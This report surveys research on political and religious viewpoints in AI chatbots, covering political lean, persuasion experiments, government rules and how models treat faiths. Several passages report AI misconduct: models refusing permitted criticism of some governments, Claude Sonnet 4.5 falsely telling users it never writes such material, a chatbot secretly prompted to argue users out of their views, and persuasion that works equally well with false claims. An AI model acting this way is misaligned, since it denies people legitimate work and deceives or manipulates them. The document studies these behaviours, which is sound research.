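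The ranking of American companies by political lean differs between studies. Readers in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study placed OpenAI's models furthest left and Google's close to neutral, nearly the reverse of what Buyl and colleagues found. The two teams used different versions of the models and very different tasks. A company's model might describe activists warmly and still give a careful answer on the death penalty. The gaps between American products are probably small enough for the choice of test to change the ranking, whereas the gap between American and Chinese models on the topic of China appears in several kinds of test.

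The study's title overstates what its method can establish. Each model graded its own descriptions, so some of the differences could come from the grading rather than the descriptions. The researchers also knew too little about how companies built the models to identify causes. A Chinese model's praise for Chinese leaders, for example, could come from its owner's wishes, the government's rules or the text available in Chinese. The models date from 2024, and the study used Grok 1.5, which came out well before xAI's changes in 2025.

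Viewpoints therefore vary most between products that few users would compare. An American who switches from ChatGPT to Claude will probably find fewer new views on foreign policy than one who switches to a Chinese model. But some of the views the Chinese model adds may be ones that censors permit, which tell the user little about what people in China think.

### Partisan chatbots

Buyl and colleagues regard differences among models as healthy. They draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who argued that democracy needs open competition between opposed ideologies more than neutrality. On this view, the real danger is a monopoly, and a chatbot with declared politics, such as Gab's Arya, improves the market by offering something its mainstream rivals don't.

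The argument works best if people consult more than one chatbot. If conservatives use only a conservative chatbot and progressives only a progressive one, the market contains both viewpoints but each user sees only one. Someone who switched from a chatbot that set out both sides would lose one of them. Users can also end up seeing one side without choosing a partisan chatbot, because a chatbot may adapt to their politics. *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, a paper on Brazilian politics, calls the result "personalized echo chambers".

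Some evidence suggests that agreement from a chatbot does not make people more extreme. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers instructed a chatbot to strengthen or weaken people's stated views on subjects such as housing and immigration. Conversations could make people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no sign that conversations could make them more confident. Partisan chatbots may therefore harden their users' opinions less than critics fear. But their users would still miss the opposing arguments, which were the ones that had an effect in this experiment.

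An experiment that assigns conversations can't show what happens when people choose a chatbot for its politics and keep it for years. No study described here has followed such users, so it remains a guess how much competing chatbots add variety and how much they sort people by their politics.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

A political lean moves average opinion more when competing chatbots share it. If half the public used a chatbot that moved them one point to the left and the other half used one that moved them one point to the right, average opinion would not change. If everyone used chatbots that moved them one point to the left, average opinion would move one point left. In practice, the size of the shift depends on how often people encounter the lean and how strongly the chatbot argues.

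Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this over a longer period than the usual one-off survey. They built a chatbot service, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's earlier position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had the ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

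The table shows the results for basic income and those of an earlier test on the same service. Effects are in standard deviations, which measure how widely participants' opinions vary.

| What the chatbot did | Subject | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Argued covertly for eight weeks | Basic income | 0.034 |
| Gave a favourable view instead of a balanced one, in a conversation participants were paid to have | Social media | 0.168 |
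| Argued openly in one conversation | Basic income | 0.36 |

In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would have moved the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The covert campaign's effect is not distinguishable from zero (95 percent interval −1.6 to +3.7).

Part of the reason is that the covert arguments seldom came up. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. They made that change because they had reached only a third of the group after five weeks.

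Low exposure doesn't explain everything. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who received at least one argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the effect on those the instruction reached:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

This is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A typical covert conversation also had fewer words about basic income, about 54 compared with 212 in the open one.

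People in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. An owner who told the chatbot to argue harder would probably persuade more people but also be easier to catch, as happened with Grok's remarks about South Africa.

The experiment is a good test of an owner who slips one opinion into unrelated conversations, but a weaker test of the lean that researchers have measured in ordinary chatbots, which appears when people ask about politics. The social media test comes closer to that situation, although the researchers paid people to have the conversation, because participants were already discussing the subject and the test compared a slanted chatbot with a balanced one. Its effect was about five times as large as the covert campaign's, and three weeks later it was still 0.101.

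Many people would rarely discuss politics with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for late September 2026, when about 5.75 percent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues and 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting. People who often discuss politics with a chatbot would encounter its lean most, but they tend to be the hardest to persuade.

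The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions on it, so a covert campaign on abortion would probably achieve less. But they used only a system prompt, whereas a company could also fine-tune its model to be more persuasive or control the sources it cites. The participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have put them on guard.

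### What happens once a chatbot argues

When people do sit through an argument, chatbots are very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several models with human persuaders, who ranged from ordinary people to finalists and semifinalists of major debating competitions. Members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The models moved opinion 4.6 points further than the elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

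The models' advantage over the debaters seems to come from giving more information. The models averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, its checkable claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters given extra coaching. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, so a chatbot could persuade users with false information and they might not notice.

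Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation about assisted dying would therefore probably have only a small effect on opinion months later, but regular conversations might renew the effect before it disappeared.

Chatbots also differ in how persuasive they are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and the Claude models were the most persuasive. A slight lean in a persuasive model could therefore shift opinion more than a strong lean in a less persuasive one, so a slant score alone can't predict the effect on users.

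Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every political campaign had equal access to these models, the companies behind them could gain influence by deciding which positions the models will argue for. Their experiments measured how well models persuade when researchers ask them to, and give no evidence that any company has used this power.

### Suggestions while people write

A slanted writing assistant can shift users' opinions on the subject they are writing about, even if they never ask it about politics. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested words favouring one side. They were twice as likely as people who wrote alone to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and significantly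 more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

Later researchers found a similar shift on more political subjects. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people, whose stated attitudes moved toward the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University, says few people realise chatbots are pushing them to think a certain way.

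These experiments resemble ordinary use more than a debate with a chatbot does, since many people already accept suggested wording in emails and documents. But the researchers deliberately slanted the assistants and measured opinions soon after the task. Commercial assistants may lean less, and the change in opinion may fade, as it did in Hackenburg's study.

### Whether people are becoming more alike

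A chatbot could also narrow the range of views without persuading anyone of a particular position, if many people adopt its wording and ideas. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* that this is already happening. Their opinion article draws on their own and others' research, and some of its claims have much better support than others.

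| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Polishing text with a model makes writing more alike | Tested on Reddit posts, news articles and essays; it became harder to predict the writers' politics, age or gender |
| People who brainstorm with a model have more similar ideas | Tested in controlled experiments; each person also had more ideas |
| Writing with a slanted model changes opinions | Tested over a short period |
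| People absorb a model's habits, and their writing then trains later models | An argument that combines separate findings |
| Years of use change how people reason | Untested; the article calls for long-term studies |
| Owners could use a few dominant models to narrow public opinion | An argument from concentrated ownership and Chinese censorship |

The tested claims are mostly about style and creativity. Two people can write in the same style and still disagree about assisted dying, so more uniform writing doesn't prove that opinions are converging. Sourati and colleagues accept that some standardisation is useful, for instance when it protects people from prejudice against their dialect. The brainstorming experiments tested creative tasks rather than politics, but they are more relevant to viewpoint diversity, because a group that starts from the same suggestions may never think of an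 unusual position.

Testing the larger claim requires writing that people produced without a chatbot's help, which is getting harder to find. Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to answer three of their prompts, but did not use the replies as a human baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Majer and colleagues avoided the problem in their study of book reviews by using a collection that ended in 2017, five years before ChatGPT appeared.

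## Government rules on what chatbots say about politics

A government can change what chatbots say about assisted dying by influencing a few companies, whereas changing what newspapers say would mean dealing with thousands of editors. By Sensor Tower's count, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together had about 84 percent of monthly chatbot users in May 2026, so a law or contract that binds their three providers could affect most chatbot users. It can also affect users in other countries because, as Neumann and colleagues point out, a provider may apply one country's requirements everywhere to avoid the complication of running separate versions.

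### The American order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. It does not regulate what companies offer the public. Instead, it tells federal agencies which language models they may buy. The Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) prints the full text, which sets out two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
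- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Under this wording, a company might be able to sell the government an openly conservative or progressive model, as long as it disclosed the slant and the model still answered factual questions truthfully. The order is less clear about unintended slant. It bars developers only from adding slant intentionally, but its requirement that the tool be neutral doesn't mention intent.

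Agencies must write both principles into new contracts. If a company breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable period, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the company for the cost of removing the model.

### From the order to contracts

In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to update their purchasing rules by 11 March 2026. Sellers must provide at least a usage policy, a summary of the model's training and test results, user guides, and a way to report biased answers. An agency may ask for the system prompt, details of the filters, and any changes the company made to satisfy a foreign government. It can also request the results of political bias tests, such as paired-prompt tests like those Anthropic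 published in late 2025. But the guidance sets no pass mark for neutrality, and it expires after two years unless the office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages purchasing for much of the government, drafted a standard contract clause. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the March and June 2026 drafts. Most terms became milder, but the one on bias became stricter. The March draft asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a model followed the two principles, while the June draft required them to ensure it. Officials could also test a model without warning, using questions they did not have to reveal unless they took action against the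 contractor.

Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the June draft of the GSA's AI clause (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The GSA issued the clause around the start of October, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It incorporated some of the comments, so the final terms may differ from the draft. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gives 19 October as the effective date.

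The Department of Energy (2026) made the White House guidance mandatory in its purchasing in May. The Pentagon sent its buyers a memo on the two principles in October, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). By late 2026, then, the order had become part of routine purchasing, but there is no good public evidence yet that it has changed the answers ordinary users get.

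### Whose neutrality?

The case for the order is fairly strong on accuracy. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, and a model that would celebrate the achievements of every race except white people. The first is a factual error and the second is unequal treatment, whatever one's politics. A government is also entitled to decide what it buys, and officials who draft policy with a chatbot have good reason to want both sides of an argument. American readers did see a left-wing slant in most companies' models.

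The main objection is that the order's idea of neutrality favours one side. The order names only one ideology, DEI, and gives no example from the right. It lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it says DEI brings into AI models. How far institutions cause racial inequality is contested and much studied. An answer with high Overton pluralism would include the view that they cause much of it, along with opposing views, but an official could read the order as treating the first view as dogma. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) calls the implications for Black communities deeply concerning.

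The later documents partly address this objection, since both the White House guidance and the GSA's June draft restate the neutrality principle without mentioning DEI. But the order is still in force, and a company that fears losing a contract may pay more attention to what the administration dislikes than to the wording of a clause. Secret tests add to the uncertainty. If complete neutrality is impossible, as Fisher and colleagues argue, whoever writes the test questions has to decide which departures from it matter. A later administration could use the same contracts to target a different ideology.

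### Beyond government purchases

A proposal from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, would also apply to products sold to the public. The FTC published it on 1 July 2026, according to Moriarty's *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026). Under the proposal, a company may break the law if it steers a model toward aims that users did not request and would not reasonably expect. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) gives the commission's example of a developer that secretly trains a model to distort facts in order to correct "historical injustices". A company could avoid liability by disclosing its aims prominently enough to change what users expect.

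The proposal also targets American states. The FTC says that Colorado's AI law appears to coerce companies into changing their models' output to advance the state's ideological goals, and that federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it.

A duty to disclose hidden slant is appealing because users can't easily detect it, but someone has to decide which answers are distorted. The digital rights group EFF (2026) argues that the proposal would make the commission a judge of viewpoints, violating the First Amendment, and that its vagueness would let officials informally pressure developers. The International Center for Law & Economics complains that the proposal doesn't specify what would be illegal beyond a few simple examples.

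### Rules about prompts

The order directed the White House to let companies show that they are open about ideological judgements by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. The European Union also asks for system prompts, though its rules don't prescribe a viewpoint. Its voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps companies comply with the AI Act. Under the code, providers of the most advanced models write a specification covering the model's principles, the subjects it should refuse and its system prompt, and share it with the model's evaluators. This part of the code is about safety and security rather than political balance.

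Both approaches assume that an outsider can read a prompt and learn what the provider intended and how the model will behave. The research that Neumann and colleagues reviewed doesn't reliably support either assumption. Some researchers found that models consistently follow clearly ranked instructions. Others found that models lose track of instructions in long conversations, follow a lower-ranking instruction over a higher one, or answer differently when the same instructions come in a different order. The review collected researchers' claims without repeating their experiments, so it doesn't show how often prompts fail, but it shows that regulators can't assume a prompt will have its intended effect.

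Neumann and colleagues call the danger a "compliance illusion". A company could write "present all political views fairly" in its prompt and satisfy an official, while fine-tuning kept the answers slanted. Providers can also edit a prompt within hours, so the version an agency approved might soon be out of date. Neither the American guidance nor the European code requires a log of such changes.

Disclosing a chatbot's prompt can still expose crude attempts to slant its answers, such as the line in Grok's prompt that shielded Musk and Trump in February 2025. But a neutral prompt is poor evidence that the answers are neutral. Checking that requires testing the answers, as the GSA's June draft allowed, and the test questions would then matter more than the wording of the prompt.

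Neumann and colleagues also found government documents from Britain, Singapore and Australia, most of which deal with security, testing and record-keeping rather than viewpoints. Some states do forbid particular views, through laws that cover all speech. In July 2025, for example, a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts after the chatbot insulted President Erdoğan.

### China's rules

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites people to overthrow the state or damages national unity. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

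A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 describes how providers should test their models. They need at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. The second set has to include questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a provider can't pass by blocking everything sensitive and has to train the model to give acceptable answers. This training is harder for users to notice than a refusal, because an approved answer can look like an ordinary one.

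These tests examine answers, so they avoid much of the weakness of inspecting prompts. They also give providers a strong reason to build the state's position into the model itself. In IssueBench, the Chinese models wrote favourable texts about China, which is consistent with this, though Chinese training text could also explain the result.

The results can also change over time. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system that repeats requests to track refusals. In one case, they asked DeepSeek to repeat information from Wikipedia's page on Taiwan and compared its responses from February and April 2025. They describe companies' moderation policies as opaque and frequently changing, so a single test can soon be out of date.

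DeepSeek also releases its models for others to download, and an American company that runs one on its own computers doesn't have to follow Chinese content rules. The slant would remain in the downloaded copy if training had put it there, but not if it came only from filters or instructions on DeepSeek's servers. A study of how models treat political leaders provides a test of this.

### Which leaders will a model criticise?

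The Oversight Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms. For its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), researchers tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. They chose five places that enforce laws against criticising those in power (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the United States). In each place they picked four targets, such as the president's office, a named leader, a ruling party and the government as a whole.

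Two of the seven prompts asked for critical material, one for a protest flyer and the other for a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether there were good reasons to join a protest, and two concerned violence. The researchers sent every prompt five times, in English and from Australia, and collected 13,524 responses. They counted a flyer or limerick without criticism as a refusal.

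The models refused 34 percent of requests for criticism of the restrictive places and 14 percent of requests for criticism of the permissive ones. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) puts the refusal rate for China at 45 percent. Its text gives separate figures for eight of the models.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
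| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers against Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. When it refused, it sometimes falsely said that it didn't make such material about any political leader.

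The study was widely covered, including in the Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026). The headline of Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026) is slightly imprecise, because the permissive group included Japan and Taiwan. The researchers accessed the models through cloud services with the services' extra filters turned off, so the finished chatbots may behave differently.

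In this study, DeepSeek's models ran on Google's cloud, mostly in the United States, with a generic system prompt. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered all 60 opinion questions about China in the government's favour, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84 percent of its answers. Both always said that people should not protest against Chinese authorities. Only 2 percent of R1's answers about Turkey were favourable, so it was not simply deferential to governments. Because the models ran without DeepSeek's own servers and instructions, their favourable view of China must have come from their training. Further training can probably remove some of it, as Perplexity tried to do with an earlier DeepSeek model.

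DeepSeek refused to criticise restrictive governments about as often as two American models, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, so Chinese rules can't be the general explanation for these refusals.

### Law, training text or caution

A direct legal duty probably does not explain the gap, because the requests came from Australia and went mostly to American servers, and criticising a foreign leader is legal in both countries. Gemini 3 Pro did mention Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy when it refused to criticise the king, but the Oversight Board warns that a model's stated reasons are not reliable evidence of what caused its behaviour. The companies' terms require users to obey local laws, but so do xAI's, and its Grok 4 Fast never refused to write a flyer or limerick. The companies could have responded to government pressure in private, but the study has no evidence either way.

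Training text probably helps explain why chatbots refuse some requests about restrictive places. Waight and colleagues found that state media can make a model more favourable to a government, and restrictive states leave less criticism for a model to learn from. But the effect they found was strongest in local languages, so it may be weaker in the Oversight Board's tests, which used only English. Training text also can't easily explain why Gemini 3 Flash refused nothing while Gemini 3 Pro, from the same company, refused 30 percent of requests about restrictive places. The two models probably learned from similar text, so the difference more likely comes from their fine-tuning.

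Caution seems to explain the results best. Models refused to write flyers, which could help people organise, more often than limericks. When they advised against protesting in the restrictive places, 57 percent of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12 percent for the permissive places. Taiwan has strong protections for free speech, so its laws can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of requests for critical material about it, compared with 7.5 percent for the other permissive places. A habit of avoiding sensitive international disputes could explain the difference.

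Some models may have learned from fine-tuning to avoid anything that could endanger people, and from their training text that criticising certain rulers is dangerous. The law would then affect their answers indirectly, because news reports about people jailed for insulting a king would make the subject look risky. This is a guess, and the Oversight Board says it can't determine the cause from its data. Researchers could test it by giving the same requests to pretrained and fine-tuned versions of an open model. They could also tell the model that the user lives in Brisbane, where the flyer is legal, and see whether it still refuses.

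## How chatbots treat religion

A chatbot can leave religion out of an answer without the user knowing, whereas a refusal is easy to see. If someone asks how to forgive a brother, for example, the chatbot might suggest a therapist and a diary but not prayer, confession or a talk with an imam. Researchers have asked three questions about religion in chatbots' answers: whether it comes up at all, whether a model treats different faiths alike, and whether it describes a tradition as its own members would. A model can do well on one and badly on the others. For example, a chatbot that never mentions any faith treats them all alike but does badly on the first question.

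Early research was about hostility. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) had GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, complete the phrase "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times. They counted 66 completions as violent because they contained words such as "shooting" or "bomb". For Christians, the figure was about 15 percent. In *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023) found few violent completions in InstructGPT, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on human ratings. But the rate rose several-fold when they replaced the name of a religion with common personal names, such as typical Muslim ones. Fine-tuning had apparently made InstructGPT less likely to produce violent completions in response to the word "Muslim" without removing the underlying association between Muslims and violence. An early ChatGPT model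 was much more biased against Muslims than InstructGPT, though less so than GPT-3. These models are long out of use, and most recent studies are about less obvious faults.

### Whether religion comes up at all

*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty et al., 2026) uses the term "omissive bias" for a model's systematic failure to bring up a relevant perspective. Most tests of bias can't detect this because they look for something present in an answer, such as a slur or a stereotype. The paper's AllFaith benchmark has 150 questions on personal and moral matters, such as "How to practice forgiveness?" and "What happens after we die?" The researchers asked 27 models each question once, with no system prompt. An LLM judge then checked the answers for any reference to a religious idea, practice or leader, giving full credit even if an answer only included a pastor in a list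 of people to talk to.

The models averaged 0.084 on a scale from 0 to 1, so about one answer in twelve mentioned religion. Most scored close to 0.1, though Grok 4.20 mentioned religion noticeably more often. Wingate and colleagues suggest that posts from X in its training text could be the reason, but did not test this.

The researchers asked 1,125 Americans to each rate ten questions from 1 to 5 according to whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion. The ratings averaged around 3, which meant "maybe".

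The models scored low largely because of how the researchers chose the questions. They started with 343 and kept the 150 on which the models' answers differed most from what people expected. Chatbots that mentioned religion in every answer to the other 193 questions could still have scored zero on the benchmark. The score of 0.084 therefore describes the questions on which chatbots differ most from expectations, and the rate for everyday moral questions in general is probably higher.

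The earlier step of choosing questions also favoured the researchers' conclusion, because it was based on the assumption that religion belongs in the answers. Most of the questions came from real conversations with ChatGPT, and the language model that selected them was instructed to keep only those for which an answer without religion would probably be incomplete.

The comparison with people has a different weakness, because it is between what people expect and what models do. The survey asked about questions that might come up "between two ordinary people" and did not mention chatbots. Someone might expect a neighbour to bring up God without wanting a chatbot to do so. It is also unclear how often a chatbot should mention religion when the average person says "maybe".

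A better result is the correlation between people's expectations and the models' answers across all 343 questions. It was only 0.257, so models were not much more likely to mention religion where people most expected it. The correlation may be low partly because the average ratings for most questions were close to 3, and a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation.

The paper also contradicts itself about grief. Its abstract says models bring up religion less readily for practical troubles such as grief, marriage and addiction than for abstract questions about death or truth, and its discussion lists grief among the lowest-scoring subjects. But the results section lists grief among the higher-scoring themes, and meaning and purpose among the lower ones. The two passages use different names for the subjects, so they may describe different versions of the question set.

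The researchers dropped questions that showed little mismatch, which makes comparisons between subjects unreliable. If models often mentioned religion in answers about grief, for example, those questions would have been left out. Chatbots may treat religion as philosophy rather than as practical help, but AllFaith doesn't establish this.

The benchmark comes from a consortium of four American universities with religious ties: Brigham Young (Latter-day Saint), Baylor (Baptist), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish). The B. H. Roberts Foundation, named after a Latter-day Saint leader, and the Simmons Research Endowment funded it. Of the 41 questions that did not come from real conversations, 26 came from Latter-day Saint sources and none from Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist ones. The researchers published their prompts and scoring rules, so critics can check the design.

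### When leaving religion out is a fault

One of the benchmark's questions is "How old is the universe?" People's expectation of religious content in the answer was 0.65 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the models scored 0.00. GPT-5.4 answered that the universe is about 13.8 billion years old and explained how scientists measure its age. Wingate and colleagues comment that the answer fails to acknowledge creation narratives or creationists' views.

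This omission is reasonable because the age of the universe is a settled fact, and offering a few thousand years as a rival estimate would be false balance. The user also didn't ask what believers think. A high expectation score shows that many people associate the subject with religion, but that doesn't make the answer a matter of values. The question also doesn't fit the benchmark's own rules very well, since the instructions for sorting the ChatGPT conversations included discarding mainly factual questions.

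The paper's other sample question is a better case for its argument. A user says they made many mistakes in the past year and asks what to do. GPT-5.4 suggested sorting the mistakes into groups, apologising to people and drawing up rules for next year. No evidence can settle how a person should deal with guilt, and large groups of people would answer with confession, repentance or prayer. An answer that leaves these out has lower coverage, just as an answer on assisted dying does if it omits the religious objection. (GPT-5.4 did suggest talking to a "spiritual advisor", but the paper presents the answer as one with no religious content, so the judge may have missed some references.)

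The case for mentioning religion is strongest when the user wants guidance on how to live and the answer already lists other sources of help. A chatbot that recommends a friend, a therapist or a coach could add a member of the clergy in a few words, without assuming that the user is religious. Wingate and colleagues also suggest that the chatbot could ask whether the user would like a religious perspective.

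A provider that trained its model to maximise the AllFaith score would probably end up with one that adds "or a religious leader" to every answer, which would earn a perfect score without telling anyone what any faith teaches. The researchers acknowledge that they measured only whether the models mentioned religion, not the quality of what they wrote about it.

The researchers don't believe that any company told its chatbot to avoid religion, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rules hardly mention. They suspect that chatbots leave it out as a side effect of being trained to give safe, broadly acceptable advice. This is plausible, because fine-tuning also made models drop less common ideas about climate policy. But the researchers tested only finished models, so the omission could also come from the training text.

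### Scoring answers by Christian standards

Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, set a much higher standard than a single mention. Most of them work for Gloo, a technology company that serves churches. They asked 20 models 807 questions about health, money, relationships and other parts of life. LLM judges scored the answers once by general criteria and once by Christian ones, which reward biblical grounding and a sense that God gives life a purpose.

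| Area | General criteria | Christian criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Faith | 79 | 48 |
| Happiness | 82 | 61 |
| Finances | 83 | 67 |
| Health | 80 | 75 |
| All seven areas | 78 | 61 |

One user had trouble forgiving a close friend. A typical answer said that forgiveness helps a person heal, and it suggested keeping a journal or seeing a therapist. This answer scored well on the general criteria but poorly on the Christian ones, because it treated forgiveness as a way of coping rather than a duty. An answer that cited the Bible and recommended prayer scored well on the Christian criteria.

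Skytland and colleagues conclude that chatbots have their own worldview, which they call "procedural secularism". It avoids claims about God, puts individual choice first and uses the language of therapy. They have a point that a secular default is not neutral, and Fisher and colleagues argued much the same about moderate political answers. A person who reads the same kind of advice for years may come to think of it as common sense.

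The scores are lower because the criteria changed, however, and Muslim, Buddhist or humanist criteria would presumably lower them too. Without that comparison, the study can't show that chatbots neglect Christianity more than other outlooks. The researchers accept that models can write from a Christian standpoint when a user asks, but found that they didn't give Christian answers to people who hadn't asked for them. If a provider trained its chatbot to score well, a Hindu with credit card debt might receive advice about stewardship before God.

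### Advice on changing faith

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models treat faiths alike by asking 20 of them for advice on conversion. In each message, a user said they had belonged to one group their entire life, felt drawn to another and wanted the model's thoughts. The study covered every possible switch between 14 affiliations, including atheism and agnosticism. This took 182 messages to each model and produced 3,640 answers.

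GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it), with 4 as neutral. On a sample of 28 answers, its score was within one point of the consensus of six human raters 88 percent of the time.

Two measures summarise how a model behaves. For each affiliation, let *J* be the model's average score when the user wants to join it and *L* the average when the user wants to leave it. Then

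supportiveness = average of (*J* + *L* − 8) over all affiliations

asymmetry = average of |*J* − *L*| over all affiliations

Suppose there were only two faiths, A and B. One model gives a 5 to a user who wants to move from B to A, and a 3 to a user who wants to move from A to B. For A, *J* is 5 and *L* is 3, and for B it is the reverse. Supportiveness is 0, because encouragement and discouragement cancel out, but asymmetry is 2. Another model encourages both users equally, giving each a 5, so its supportiveness is 2 and its asymmetry is 0. Israelsen and colleagues regard any level of supportiveness as defensible and are concerned only about unequal treatment.

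None of the 20 models treated all the affiliations equally. All were more supportive of joining the Catholic Church than of leaving it, and more supportive of leaving the Jehovah's Witnesses than of joining them. Compared with Catholicism, the odds that a model would encourage joining the Witnesses were 67 percent lower, and the odds that it would encourage leaving them were 58 percent higher. For atheism, the odds were 17 percent lower for joining and 103 percent higher for leaving. On average, the models supported moves both to and from atheism, but they supported moves away from it more strongly.

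Averages can hide disagreement between models. Buddhism was close to even on average, but only because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured it while Grok 4.20, GPT-5.4 and others disfavoured it. Anthropic's models tended to discourage any change of faith, while other companies' models tended to encourage it.

Grok 4.20 had by far the highest asymmetry. For every affiliation, more than a fifth of its answers were strongly for or against the change. It told a Buddhist drawn to Catholicism that a lasting attraction might be "what Christians call grace". That answer scored 7, the maximum. It advised a Catholic drawn to Buddhism to practise Catholicism more deeply and warned against "spiritual tourism", which scored 2. Unlike several of its rivals, Grok also favoured becoming an atheist or agnostic, so it was not simply pro-religious.

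Other models were sometimes just as one-sided. When an agnostic user felt drawn to the Latter-day Saints, DeepSeek v3.1 answered as if it were a member of the church and suggested that the Holy Spirit might be at work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised the same user to talk to former members as well as devoted ones.

### What causes the unequal treatment

Israelsen and colleagues used a standard statistical method to divide up the variation in the scores.

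| Source of the variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Which affiliation the user wants to join | 17.9% |
| Which affiliation the user wants to leave | 12.3% |
| How encouraging the model is in general | 14.8% |
| Differences between models over particular affiliations | 21.1% |
| Everything else | 34.0% |

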